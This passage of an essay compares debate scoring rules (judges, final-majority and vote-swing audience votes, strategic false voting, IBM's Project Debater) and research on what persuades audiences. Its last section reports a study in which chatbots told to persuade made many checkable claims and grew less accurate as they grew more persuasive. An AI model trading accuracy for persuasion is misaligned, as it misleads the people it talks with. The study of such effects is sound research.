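# Scoring Rules in Competitive Debate: Audience Persuasion, Rebuttal Counting and What Each Rewards

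## What a debate verdict could measure

In competitive debate, two sides speak in turn for and against a set statement, called the motion, under fixed time limits, and at the end somebody names a winner. Most debates take place at school and university tournaments, where each team debates many times in a few days. Speakers seldom choose their side. Aktar, Üzelgün and colleagues point out in *An Overview and Comparison of Contemporary Debate Formats* that the major formats assign sides regardless of the debaters' personal views.

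A scoring rule determines the winner of a debate. It may be based on an audience vote, a record of which arguments the other side answered, or a trained judge's overall assessment. The choice of rule can change who wins, even when the speeches are the same.

### An invented debate

Suppose the motion is that the city should close its centre to private cars. Pro, the side in favour, makes five arguments in its opening speech. Con replies to some of them and develops one argument of its own.

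| Label | Argument | How its side makes it | The other side's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Cleaner air | Developed in full | A good answer |
| P2 | Fewer road deaths | Developed in full | A good answer |
| P3 | More trade for shops | One sentence | A good answer |
| P4 | Quieter streets | One sentence | None |
| P5 | Lower repair bills | One sentence | None |
| C1 | Disabled and suburban residents lose access to the hospital | Developed in full | One weak sentence |

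In its last speech Pro repeats P4 and P5 and says that they outweigh Con's case.

Con never mentioned two of Pro's five arguments, though Pro had given those two only a sentence each. Pro barely addressed the one argument about people who may not reach a doctor. The scoring rule determines whether either lapse means that side loses the debate.

### Truth, reasoning, skill and persuasion

A win could be evidence that the winning side was right about the motion, reasoned better, debated more skilfully, or changed more minds.

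A speaker can argue badly for a true motion. Suppose the motion is that smoking causes lung cancer, and the speaker defending it offers only the story of a grandfather who smoked and died. If an able opponent rebuts the story, a verdict for the opponent would accurately reflect the speeches but would be a very poor guide to the medical facts.

It is harder to say what would make a claim about the car ban true, because the answer depends partly on how much a quiet street is worth against a longer trip to hospital. Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, argues that people can still sensibly call such claims true or false, and that the purpose of debate is to test them. In the 1970s, David Zarefsky, a debate coach and scholar of argument, developed a way of judging called "hypothesis testing", based on a similar idea. Goodnight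 and Mitchell (2008), in *Forensics as Scholarship*, explain that the judge doubts the motion, as a scientist doubts a hypothesis, until the side asserting it has overcome the doubt. A motion that survives deserves more confidence, but how much more depends on how strong the opponent was.

A side reasons well when its evidence supports its conclusions and its replies identify real faults in the other side's case. A side that reasons well can still be wrong. In 1920, for example, a geologist could have argued carefully from the available evidence that the continents do not move.

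Debating skill includes delivery, clear organisation and a sense of which arguments deserve the time, as well as reasoning. In Fisher, Dean, White and colleagues' *Debates*, a symposium in which Tennessee coaches explained how they judge, Jim Holm describes a debate between two better-than-average speakers and a team with one good speaker and one very poor one. The judge gave the stronger pair higher marks for speaking but gave their opponents the win, because the good opponent had refuted the causal claim on which the pair's case rested. Holm thought this the wrong way to decide, though a judge who cared only about reasoning could easily defend it. Judges gave the win to the team with fewer points often enough that Steinfatt (1966), in *A Factor Analytic Study of the Evaluation of College Debates*, reports their usual excuse, which was that one item on the ballot, such as analysis, mattered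 much more than the rest.

A verdict could instead measure whether a speaker changed minds. A speaker can do this with an invented statistic that nobody in the room checks, while excellent arguments may change no minds if everybody agreed at the outset. The result also depends on who came. Suburban commuters will respond to C1 differently from people who live in the centre and walk to work.

Jacobs adds a standard that fits none of these neatly. Besides the strength of the arguments and their fit to an audience, Jacobs asks whether the procedure brought the claims and the objections to them fully into the open. By that standard, Con's silence on P4 and P5 is a fault even if both arguments are weak, because nobody in the room learned what Con would have said about them.

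### Johnson's three models

Steven Johnson, an American debate coach, describes three models of how judges decide in *Winning Debates* (2009), a guide to the style of the World Universities Debating Championship. Under the "truth of motion" model, the judge asks whether the motion holds after the speeches and votes accordingly. Under "skill of debaters", the judge compares the performances without deciding whether the motion holds. Under "movement", the judge asks how far each team shifted the judge's own view from its starting point.

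Johnson prefers to judge teams by movement, or how far they shift the judge's view, which keeps attention on the arguments while still crediting what each team did with them. Judging by the truth of the motion gives an advantage to whichever side the judge already favoured, and it cannot separate two teams on the same side in a four-team debate. Judging by the debaters' skill can end up rewarding polish. Under movement, a team with the harder side of the motion can win by shifting the judge's view a long way, even if it doesn't quite prove its case.

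It is hard to measure how far a speech moves a judge, because judges estimate the change in their own views, usually without a record of what they thought beforehand. Two judges who started with different views may honestly report different amounts of change after the same speech. Shifting a judge's view is also a kind of persuasion, even if it persuades only one trained listener who has promised to be fair, so a clever bad argument can do it.

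### The main formats

The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate*, a guide for judges at American school tournaments, covers most of the formats used there. In policy debate, two teams of two argue over a motion that stays the same for the whole school year and normally proposes a change in government policy. The judge, often a coach or former debater, decides whether the case for the change held up against the other team's attacks. Lincoln-Douglas debate has one speaker on each side and tends to centre on values and ethics, and the judge decides who made the better case on those terms. Public Forum also has teams of two, but the motion changes every month or two and a coin flip settles the sides. Its judges often include people with no debate training or experience, who vote for the team they found more convincing. In all of these formats, the Association wants judges to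 take notes, keep their personal views of the topic out of the decision, and justify it using arguments the debaters actually made. Judges also mark individual speakers on the ballot, separately from the win.

In British Parliamentary, the format of the world universities championship, four teams of two compete in one debate. A panel of judges ranks the teams by how well each would persuade an "ordinary intelligent voter". In World Schools, two teams of three debate each other, and the judges mark each speech. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) gives 40% of the marks to style, 40% to content and 20% to strategy, and each judge votes for the team with the higher total. A team with weaker content can therefore still win a judge's vote if its style marks are high enough.

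Oxford-style debates usually take place before a paying or invited audience, which decides the winner. *Winning a Debate* statistically analyzes the Intelligence Squared series, in which the audience votes before and after the speeches. The side with the larger vote swing (the change in its share of the vote) wins.

Trained judges in these formats are not allowed to vote for a side just because they believe it. WSDC describes its model judge as someone who sets aside any personal opinion of the motion and judges the debate that took place. The verdict can still depend on reasoning, skill and persuasion, which each format weights differently.

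### From public audiences to expert judges

Early American college debates did not have trained judges. Jacobs dates the first debate between colleges to 5 May 1881, when student societies from Illinois College and Knox College met, and contests spread quickly after Harvard debated Yale in 1892. Goodnight and Mitchell recount that universities signed contracts with one another to hold these debates before public audiences. According to *The Objectivity of Debate Judges* (Scott, 1954), the hosts invited or hired important people, such as governors and judges, to decide them.

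Important people who judged debates brought their own opinions with them. Llano's *The counterfeit presentment* describes a debate that Princeton lost to Harvard because the judges thought it their patriotic duty to vote against a defence of British government. In another, the University of Chicago beat Columbia because the judges felt that Columbia had presented too much evidence for anyone to answer. The participants responded by drafting the first formal rules for judges. These barred judges from deciding on the merits of the question and directed them to consider the logic of the argument, the strength of the replies, preparation and form. Llano sees this as the moment when the debate judge became distinct from the ordinary listener.

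The question of what the judge should do instead was still open. *Metaphors of Game and Education in Debate* (Alford, 2018) follows the quarrel among James O'Neill, William Hawley Davis and Judge Hugh Neal Wells in the *Quarterly Journal of Public Speaking* between 1915 and 1917. O'Neill soon restated his position in a textbook, *A Manual of Debate and Oral Discussion* (1920), which distinguishes three ways to vote.

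A legislator votes on the motion itself and draws on everything he knows and believes. O'Neill objected to judging a contest this way. He argued that nobody overturns a mature judge's convictions in a few minutes, so the organisers could collect the votes by post weeks beforehand and get the same result.

A judge voting as a juryman considers only the evidence presented, and finds against the motion unless its defenders have fully proved it. O'Neill objected that debaters never have time to prove a motion fully, so the side defending it would almost always lose. The vote would also reward luck, since one side often has better evidence available.

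A critic votes for the team that did the better debating overall. O'Neill thought this was the only proper verdict, and that only people who could recognize good debating were fit to give it.

Wells favoured judging debates as a juror would. As Richard Dean summarises the exchange in *Debates*, Wells held that skill cannot be separated from the arguments because it gives them their force. Davis, who taught at Bowdoin College, wanted contests to resemble public debate as closely as possible and complained that coaches, when they judged, rewarded habits that would baffle a public audience. But he did not trust audiences either, and instead proposed a selected jury, drawn from the audience, that would apply public standards (Rief, 2018, *(Re)Designing the Debate Tournament for Civic Life*).

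Some of O'Neill's objections to the juror are stronger than others. If a judge lowers the standard of proof from certainty to "more likely than not", the motion's defenders no longer lose by default. The luck of which side a team draws is harder to remove from a single debate, though a tournament can even it out by making teams switch sides, as later tournaments did. The critic's vote, in turn, is only as good as the critics' idea of good debating, and Davis suspected that the coaches' idea had come to differ from everybody else's.

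Convenience was a major reason that a single expert judge replaced the audience. Southwestern College in Winfield, Kansas, held the first invitational tournament in 1923. A tournament packs many debates into a short time, and organisers made that possible by using one judge, generally a coach from another college. Goodnight and Mitchell also link the format to the need to save on travel during the Depression of the 1930s.

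For a while, some colleges combined judges' votes with an audience vote. In April 1925 Stanford debated Utah Agricultural College on whether the United States should admit Japanese immigrants on the same basis as Europeans, with Stanford against. Rief reconstructs the unusual voting arrangement, which gave one vote each to a debate coach, a political scientist and the audience as a whole. Both judges chose Utah, but the audience chose Stanford, 64 to 44. The coach credited Utah with better organisation, evidence and rebuttal. Rief suspects that the audience may have voted for what Californians already believed, since excluding Japanese immigrants was popular there. The reports give only the final count, so we cannot tell whether Stanford's speakers changed anyone's mind.

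At a Nebraska tournament in 1951, Scott tested whether coaches' own opinions affected their judging. Forty-four college coaches stated on a questionnaire which side of the motion they favoured and how strongly, then gave 158 decisions over two days. Scott made 85 statistical comparisons of their decisions and ratings and found no significant effect of opinion. This is decent evidence against strong bias, but it covers only one tournament, and with 158 decisions spread over several groups of judges, a mild bias could have gone unnoticed.

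Once debates no longer had audiences, debaters had little reason to speak for them. Jacobs quotes Mark Arnold, the coach of a national championship team in 1974, who called debate "an intellectual game which employs speech communication merely as a convenience". By then debates had the expert judges O'Neill wanted, but many of them did not vote on the basis he had in mind. Dean reports that coaches had come to prefer judging on the issues, which is closer to what Wells had wanted.

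### Reliability and validity

Complaints about judging often confuse two faults that measurement theory separates, low reliability and low validity. Reliability is how consistently different judges, or the same judge on two occasions, reach the same verdict on the same debate. Validity is how well a verdict measures what it is meant to measure, so it always depends on the target. For example, an audience vote before and after a debate is a direct, if rough, measure of changed minds but a poor measure of whether the motion is true.

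Judges who all voted for the louder team would be perfectly reliable, but their verdicts would measure nothing of interest. Disagreement, however, limits how valid verdicts can be. Suppose that every debate has one correct winner and that two judges disagree in 30 debates out of 100. One of them is wrong in each of those 30, so at least 30 of their 200 verdicts are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 85 per cent. It can be much lower, because both may be wrong in debates where they agree.

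O'Neill expected competent critics to mostly agree and thought unanimous decisions were becoming more common, but offered no figures. The world universities championship ran for about 35 years without an authoritative guide to judging. The *Debating and Judging Manual* (WUDC, 2023) attributes inconsistent decisions to the lack of a guide, which left judges to rely on "personal intuition and their local debating norms". A written standard should help judges agree, but whether it also helps them pick the better reasoners depends on what it tells them to look for.

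Checking whether judges' verdicts are valid requires a comparison with people outside the judges' own circle. For *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges*, lay judges watched debates in panels of three, as silent members of an audience, and each wrote down a verdict before the panel discussed it. These separate verdicts show how far lay judges agree with one another. Comparing lay judges' decisions with those of experienced judges checks validity if the experienced judges are trying to pick the team that would persuade an intelligent outsider. If they are trying to pick the team that reasoned better, agreement with the lay judges is much weaker evidence, because both groups may fall for the same bad argument.

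## Deciding by audience vote and vote swing

Organisers who let the audience decide a debate can count the votes in two ways. Under the final-majority rule, the side with more votes after the speeches wins. Under the vote-swing rule, the side with the larger gain wins, where gain is a side's share of the vote after the speeches minus its share before. People can choose "undecided" in either vote.

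Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate, uses the swing rule. The organisers don't announce the result of the first vote until the end, according to Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* The Soho Forum, a monthly libertarian-themed series in New York, also decides its debates by swing.

### The car ban put to the vote

Suppose 100 people hear the debate about closing the city centre to private cars. Before the speeches, 50 are for the ban, 20 are against and 30 are undecided. Afterwards, 56 are for, 38 are against and 6 are undecided. Pro wins the final vote 56 to 38, but Con wins on swing because it gained 18 votes and Pro gained only 6.

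To find out who moved where, the organisers have to match each person's second vote to the first. Suppose they do, and get this:

| Vote before | For after | Against after | Undecided after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 42 | 7 | 1 | 50 |
| Against | 1 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| Undecided | 13 | 12 | 5 | 30 |
| Total after | 56 | 38 | 6 | 100 |

Con took seven of Pro's supporters and lost one of its own. Among the undecided, 13 moved to Pro and 12 to Con. The table doesn't show why anyone moved. The seven who left Pro may have worried about access to the hospital, or they may just have liked Con's speaker.

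In real debates, the side with the larger swing sometimes finishes with fewer votes. In an episode of the series *That's Debatable*, according to an announcement on MultiVu, the audience began 57% for the motion, 20% against and 23% undecided, and ended 59% for and 37% against. Lawrence Summers and Allison Schrager, who opposed the motion, won with a gain of 17 points, though most of the audience still disagreed with them. In a debate on psychedelics, Open to Debate reports that the opponents rose from 11% to 30%, winning the swing, while the supporters fell from 74% to 62%.

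The argument for counting swings is that a final majority mostly reflects what the audience believed before the debate. *Winning a Debate* applies both rules to 88 Intelligence Squared debates. Under the final-majority rule, the side that started ahead nearly always won, except in a few debates with unusually large swings.

### Room to gain

A side that starts with 50% of the audience can gain at most 50 points, while a side that starts with 20% can gain 80. The economist Bryan Caplan complained about this in Econlib (2020) just after winning a debate on immigration under the swing rule. He wrote that if nobody agrees with you at the start, "you cannot lose." That is true only if nobody is undecided either. If the other side starts with 60 voters out of 100 and the remaining 40 are undecided, you lose by 30 points when 35 of them join the other side and 5 join you.

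Caplan is right about the general tendency, though. Suppose 70 people are for a motion and 30 are against, and each side converts one in ten of the other's supporters. The popular side loses seven people and gains three, so the unpopular side wins the swing even though the two were equally persuasive by that measure.

Robin Hanson, another economist, looked for this pattern in the first 27 Intelligence Squared US debates. *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, reports that the side that started behind almost always gained a lot. Hanson guessed that giving a position half the time in a serious public event makes the two sides seem closer to equally plausible. He concluded that the popular side should refuse to debate, provided nobody can hold the refusal against it.

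If a favourite starts with 90 supporters and 10 opponents and loses a tenth of its supporters, it has to convert nine of the ten opponents to stay level. Even very good arguments might not do that, since those ten may be the most stubborn people in the room. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the favourite had no excuse, because a position that deserves 90% support ought to win nine people for every one that the other side wins.

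Alex Tabarrok, also an economist, had a different reason to find it suspicious that the minority position tended to grow. In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), he argued that evenly matched debaters should not, on average, change an audience's views. If rational people could predict which way new information would move them, they would have moved already.

This argument holds for people's confidence but not for their votes. Suppose 100 people are each 55% sure that a motion is right, and all vote for it. After a good debate, half of them are 65% sure and half are 45% sure. Their average confidence is still 55%, but the vote has gone from 100–0 to 50–50. Nobody was irrational and neither side was better, but the motion lost half its votes because its supporters only slightly favoured it to begin with.

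Tabarrok's measure of support also exaggerates the effect, because it leaves out the undecided and compares each side's share of the rest. Suppose the 30 undecided people in the car-ban audience had split evenly and nobody else had moved, for a final vote of 65 to 35. Pro's share of the decided voters would have dropped from 71% to 65%, as if it had lost support. Under the swing rule, the debate would have been a tie, with each side gaining 15 points.

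Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, used the same measure on a larger set of 119 debates. The share of decided voters moved towards the winning side by 10.3 percentage points on average. The median was 15.3 points for debates on science and technology but only 7.6 for politics. Positions that started out popular tended to lose support, most of all on science and technology. On economics and politics the link was much weaker, and a popular position was about as likely to gain as an unpopular one. This difference between topics is hard to explain only by popular positions having less room to gain, since that is true whatever the topic. Drutman suggests that audiences know less about scientific and technical questions and have fewer party loyalties to guide them.

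The analysis of 88 debates in *Winning a Debate* is a better test of the rule because it compares the two sides' gains in points. It finds no obvious advantage for the unpopular side across most of the range of starting support, with most positions starting between 20% and 50%. But when the side for the motion started with 60% or more, it lost six of seven debates. In the 11 debates where it started with at least 55%, its changes in support were lower than in the rest, and a standard test gave a 0.42% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. That figure is less impressive because the 55% cutoff was chosen after looking at the data. No similar pattern appeared when the side against the motion started far ahead.

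Mart (2020), in *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*, counted 39 debates. The side against the motion won 22, the side for it won 15, and two were draws. In debates between a libertarian and a non-libertarian position, the libertarian side won 16 of the 21 that had a winner. If libertarian positions were already popular with that audience, scoring by vote swing did not stop them from winning. We don't know how popular they were because Mart gives no starting votes.

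The handicap is probably real for a side that starts with a large majority, but there isn't much evidence of it for a side that starts at 40%.

### What people mean by their first vote

The swing rule treats the first vote as an accurate record of what people thought. Tabarrok doubted this because so many people claimed to be undecided. In one debate, about 30% of the audience said they were undecided on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. Tabarrok found it hard to believe that so many people had heard nothing in the previous ten years to settle the question, yet most of them made up their minds in one evening. Tabarrok thought the best explanation was that they were lying.

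A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested a more charitable explanation, that people call themselves undecided because it seems right to look open-minded before hearing the speeches. Somebody who leans slightly one way could also honestly tick "undecided", then tick the side they lean towards after hearing both cases.

Whatever the reason, it can change the result. Suppose the 12 people who first voted undecided and then voted against the car ban had opposed it all along, while the 13 who went from undecided to Pro really were undecided. Con would then have started with 32 supporters instead of 20, and its true gain would be 6 points, the same as Pro's.

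People can also change their reading of the motion without changing their view of the subject. Caplan argued for the motion "Let anyone take a job anywhere" and lost. In Econlib (2013), Caplan suggested that many people first voted for it because they were broadly friendly to immigration by American standards, then voted against it because the debate made them notice that it literally meant *anyone* and *anywhere*. Caplan admitted that this sounded like a sore loser's story. Caplan's one piece of evidence was that a teammate seemed to hold exactly that moderately pro-immigration view.

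Still, the mechanism is plausible. Some of the 50 people who first supported the car ban may only have wanted less traffic. When Con mentions disabled residents who need to drive to hospital, they realise that the motion covers those residents' cars too. It seems reasonable to give Con credit for that, because getting people to notice what a proposal would do is part of arguing well, even if nobody's opinion of traffic has changed.

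The first vote also affects which arguments are worth making. An argument that everyone knows has already influenced that vote, so a speaker gains little by repeating it. Caplan thinks the most effective arguments are ones the audience seldom hears, understands at once and finds appealing. Caplan's example for an audience of young Democrats is that immigration could hurt poor Americans. Caplan calls such tactics sleazy and offers no data on how well they work. Honest speakers face the same incentive too. Cleaner air may be the best reason to close the city centre to cars, but Pro could explain it perfectly and still win nobody over if everyone who cares about clean air already supported the ban.

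### Voting falsely on purpose

A committed supporter who votes honestly both times adds nothing to their side's swing. If they instead vote for the *other* side first and their own side second, their side gains a vote and the other side loses one. In an audience of 100, that changes the margin by two percentage points.

Con won the car-ban debate by 12 points. If six of Pro's loyal supporters had falsely voted against the ban in the opening vote, the starting totals would have been 44 for and 26 against. With the same final vote, each side would have gained 12, and the debate would have been tied. A seventh false vote would have made Pro the winner.

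Under the final-majority rule, nobody has a reason to misreport their first vote, because it doesn't count. But a side can gain an advantage by filling the audience with friends. Under the swing rule, friends who vote honestly don't help their side, and they leave it fewer people to win over.

Gene Epstein, the Soho Forum's director, had to deal with the problem after a debate on 8 December 2021. The motion was that some vaccine mandates are justified because they save so many lives (*2021 EVENTS*), and the side against it won by 2.43 percentage points. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* acknowledges that a Substack post from the winning side had proposed gaming the vote. The Forum labelled the result "open to question".

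Epstein nevertheless defends the system. He believes the vast majority vote sincerely, and that insincere votes tend to cancel out because both sides have them. He also treats any margin below five points as a tie, which applies to 14 of the Forum's first 60 debates. He points out that only a handful of subscribers read the Substack post and that nobody knows whether any of them voted.

A handful of false votes could have been enough to change the result. In an audience of 300, four people who voted falsely the first time would shift the margin by 2.67 points, which is more than the winning side's margin. There is also little reason to expect false votes to cancel out when only one side has asked for them. Epstein's five-point threshold is a better safeguard, because more than 2.5% of the audience would have to cheat for the same side to turn a tie into a five-point win. However, the threshold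 is informal, and the nominal winner of a dead heat still gets the prize, a Tootsie Roll.

The Forum's voting app counts only people who vote both times, so a side can't gain just because people leave. Without this rule, if an audience of 100 split evenly and ten supporters of the motion went home early, the side against it would rise to 56% without persuading anybody.

### Moves that cancel out

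Published totals can hide a lot of movement, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* reports that in a debate on whether Western democracy is threatening suicide, 8% of the audience switched from for to against and another 8% from against to for. The undecided share fell from 28% to 6%, and the side for the motion won because it picked up most of those voters.

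Even the organisers sometimes misread the totals. In a debate on globalization, the share against the motion rose from 45% to 61%, so at least 16% of the audience must have joined that side, and more if anyone left it during the debate. Open to Debate's guide to the format gives 16% as the share of the audience who changed their minds, when it is only the minimum.

Since 2012, Intelligence Squared has recorded how individual audience members' votes change, which allows other ways of scoring debates. *Winning a Debate* tries a rule under which a side must convert a larger percentage of the other side's supporters than the other side converts of its own, and also attract a larger percentage of the undecided. If each side is ahead on one count, neither wins.

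In six of the 88 debates, this rule picks the opposite winner from the swing rule. One of them was on the motion that safe spaces are dangerous. The side for the motion fell from 57% to 56%, while the side against it rose from 25% to 35% and so won on the swing. But the side for the motion converted 44% of its opponents and lost only 26% of its own supporters to them. It also won 39% of the undecided voters, while the other side won 33%. It lost on the swing because it started with more than twice as many supporters as the other side, so 26% of its supporters was more people than 44% of its opponents. In all six reversals, the side that started out more popular lost on the swing and won on proportions.

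Counting proportions creates the opposite bias. Sides that started with at least half the audience nearly always won under this rule, because a few converts are a large percentage of a small opposing group. In the car-ban debate, Pro's single convert is 5% of Con's original supporters. Con would need to convert two or three of Pro's supporters to match that.

| Measure | Pro | Con | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
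| Final share | 56% | 38% | Pro |
| Gain in points | +6 | +18 | Con |
| Opponents converted | 1 of 20 (5%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | Con |
| Undecided won over | 13 of 30 (43%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | Pro |
| Proportional rule | Ahead on the undecided | Ahead on converts | Nobody |

Under the proportional rule, a lead of one undecided voter is enough to deny Con the win, which seems a lot of weight to put on one person.

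Another option, proposed by a reader of Caplan's 2020 post, is to ask how strongly people hold their views. ProCon's *Arthur N. Rupe Debate Series in LA* reports a debate on whether your vote really matters, in which people also rated the intensity of their opinion from 1 to 10. Support for "yes" fell from 63.6% to 36.8%, and the average intensity among those answering yes fell from 7.8 to 5.0. Intensity ratings can detect when a supporter becomes much less sure without switching sides, though they also give people another answer to exaggerate.

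One commenter on Overcoming Bias wanted to poll people again a week or a month later. The commenter argued that listeners polled straight after a debate may just name the side whose arguments they remember best. A later poll would show whether a change of opinion had lasted, although by then people would have talked to friends and read other things.

The organisers don't claim that the vote settles much. Epstein sees it mainly as a way to add drama to the evening, and says the real judges are the tens of thousands who watch or listen later. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that people who had voted the same way twice often said they were surprised to find the other side's arguments intellectually respectable. Rosenkranz counts that as a victory, although it doesn't affect the vote swing.

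### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

The best-known vote of this kind took place on 11 February 2019 in San Francisco, where IBM's Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championship. Project Debater was a computer system that built its speeches from claims and evidence it found in about 400 million newspaper articles, and from more general arguments its developers had prepared. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare for the motion that preschools should be subsidised. Each then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute summary.

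Project Debater defended preschool subsidies by citing research linking preschool to better health, higher incomes and less involvement in crime later in life. Natarajan replied that the money would largely go to middle-class families who already paid for preschool, and that other programmes would do more for the poor.

Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported subsidies and 13% opposed them. Afterwards, 62% supported them and 30% opposed them, according to Agence France-Presse's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* in The Jakarta Post (2019). Natarajan, who opposed subsidies, won by gaining 17 points, though the machine's side still had more than twice as many votes. VentureBeat (2019) misread the result as a draw in which 17% of the audience changed their minds in each direction, when in fact support had fallen by 17 points and opposition had risen by 17.

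IBM's team thought the starting vote had made the contest uneven, because Project Debater had only 21% of the audience left to win over, while Natarajan had 87% (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021, *An autonomous debating system*). Having few people left to convince can explain a small gain, but Project Debater lost 17 points, so some of its own supporters must have changed their minds.

Even so, the totals don't prove that Natarajan was more persuasive. Suppose that, out of every 100 audience members, 20 of the 79 who supported subsidies turned against them and 3 of the 13 opponents came to support them. Each side would have converted roughly a quarter of the other's supporters, and the final vote would still be 62 to 30. The totals also fit a much more one-sided debate, in which 17 people out of 100 moved to Natarajan's side and nobody moved the other way. Telling these cases apart would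 require each person's votes from before and after the debate.

The organisers also asked the audience which side had better enriched their knowledge of the subject, and this time the machine won. Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) gives the figures as 58% for Project Debater and 20% for Natarajan, and Fortune (2019) also reports that the audience preferred the machine. Noam Slonim, who led the project, says in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system scored well above its human opponents on this question in almost all their debates.

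Nobody tested what the audience had learned, so the answers show only how informed people felt. A speaker who cites many studies will probably do well on that question, whether or not the studies support the conclusion. Natarajan's main objection, that subsidies would go to the wrong families, adds few new facts but could still be a good reason to change a vote.

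## What wins over an audience

Researchers can compare debate transcripts with audience votes to look for what the side that gained support did differently, but they can't rerun a past debate with one speech changed. Experiments with chatbots come closer to that, because researchers can tell a chatbot to argue in a particular way and measure how much its listeners' opinions change.

### Taking up the other side's points

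*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed 108 Intelligence Squared US debates from September 2006 to September 2015. Each speaker gets seven minutes to open and two to close. In between, the two sides spend about half an hour in discussion, answering each other, the moderator and the audience.

The researchers used single words to represent ideas. A side's "talking points" were the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", these included "debt" and "boomer" for the side in favour, and "volunteer" and "economy" for the side against. A "discussion point" was a word that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. Each debate had about ten discussion points.

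They measured how much of its speaking time side X gave to side Y's talking points in round r as

f_r(X, Y) = (X's uses of Y's talking points in round r) ÷ (all content words X speaks in round r)

and f_r(X, X) is the same share for X's own talking points. Once the discussion began, both sides used fewer of their own talking points and more of their opponents'. Eventual winners cut back on their own slightly more than losers did, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.08).

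The clearer difference was that winners took up more of the discussion points their opponents had introduced than losers did. If the two groups behaved alike, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01). In the millennials debate, the side against the motion said that young people had an advantage as "digital natives". The side in favour replied that Generation X had founded the companies that made them digital natives. It won the debate, gaining 20 points to its opponents' 5.

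Using an opponent's word could also mean agreeing with it, or letting the opponent choose the subject. To check, three people read a random sample of 50 discussion points in context. They judged that the other side had challenged 26 and supported seven. Four were unclear, and in the other 13 the word didn't refer to a single idea. The check didn't compare winners with losers, so it doesn't show whether the winners' extra uses were also challenges.

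For each of the 105 debates that had a winner, the researchers also trained a statistical model on the other debates and had it predict who won. Using only the measures of how each side handled talking points and discussion points, the model was right 63% of the time, or 65% when it could select the most useful measures. Models that used only the length of each side's contributions, or only the words it used, did no better than chance, so winners weren't simply talking more. A model based on counts of laughter and applause was right 60% of the time.

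An accuracy of 65% means about 68 correct predictions out of 105, when guessing would get 52 or 53. The improvement is real but modest, and the sample is small. Single words are also a poor stand-in for arguments. If Con first mentions the hospital during an open discussion of the car ban, Pro could say "hospital" twice in a hopeless reply and get the same credit as for a good answer.

We also don't know whether taking up opponents' points won the votes. A side with a good case probably finds challenges easier to answer, so having the better case may lead to both more answers and more votes. A side with a bad case might gain nothing by answering more challenges.

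Still, the result is evidence against ignoring the other side when trying to win over an audience. Audiences seem to like rebuttal, or at least to favour the kind of speaker who offers it, but they may not care whether a side answers every point. Winners tended to move away from both sides' opening talking points (p = 0.05), so Con's silence on quieter streets and lower repair bills might do it very little harm with an audience like this.

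### Strong arguments and style

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate what debaters argue from how they say it. They used 118 debates from the same series, most of which were also in the earlier study. Software divided each debate into about 14 topics and treated each unbroken stretch on one topic as an argument. A topic could be strong or weak for each side, and some were strong for both.

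Nobody told the model which topics were strong. It had to infer that from the language, using features such as pronouns, emotional words, questions and the number of words spent answering an opponent. For each debate it calculated

Pro's score = max over h of w · [Φ_Pro(h) − Φ_Con(h)]

Here h is one way of labelling every topic strong or weak for each side. Φ counts a side's language features, with separate counts for strong and weak topics, and w contains the weights the model learned from other debates. Con's score is calculated the same way, with the two sides swapped. The model uses the labelling that gives each side its highest score, then predicts a win for the side with the higher score.

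This model picked the winner in 73.7% of debates (87), compared with 66.1% (78) for a model with the same language features but no topic strengths. The result depended somewhat on how the researchers set the initial labels. With random initial labels, accuracy fell to 67.8%, only two more correct debates than the model without topic strengths.

Both the model and human readers rated more topics as strong for winners than for losers. The human ratings are better evidence, because the model had learned what "strong" meant from who won, which makes its result nearly circular. Three people read arguments from 20 debates without seeing the results and judged which side was strong on each topic. On the topics that made sense to them, they rated 44.4% as strong for the eventual winners and 30.1% as strong for the losers. All three found more strong topics on the winning side, though they often disagreed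 about particular topics (their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Audiences tend to vote for arguments that strangers also find strong when they read them later. This makes it less likely that the winners succeeded through charm or a good voice alone. But the readers may have shared the audience's politics, and nobody asked them to check facts.

An exchange about abolishing the death penalty shows why that matters. A speaker for abolition said that 4.1% of capital convictions were of innocent people and asked whether anyone would accept that error rate in flying. An opponent replied that an innocent person is more likely to die in prison under a life sentence than under a death sentence. The model rated the first argument strong and the second weak, but if the opponent's claim is true, it is a direct and fairly good reply. The model's "strength" rating only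 estimates how persuasive an argument is, so a sound argument can still score badly.

Wang and colleagues also found that answering an opponent's argument seemed to help even when the argument was weak. This fits the finding about discussion points, but the studies share so many debates that it is hardly independent confirmation.

### Many factual claims, some of them false

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 large language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared these people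 with others who had no persuasive conversation.

Researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points. Those told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, more than with any other approach. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction.

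The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested, and 75% among models that AI companies had already refined for public use.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the instructions that made the most persuasive models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

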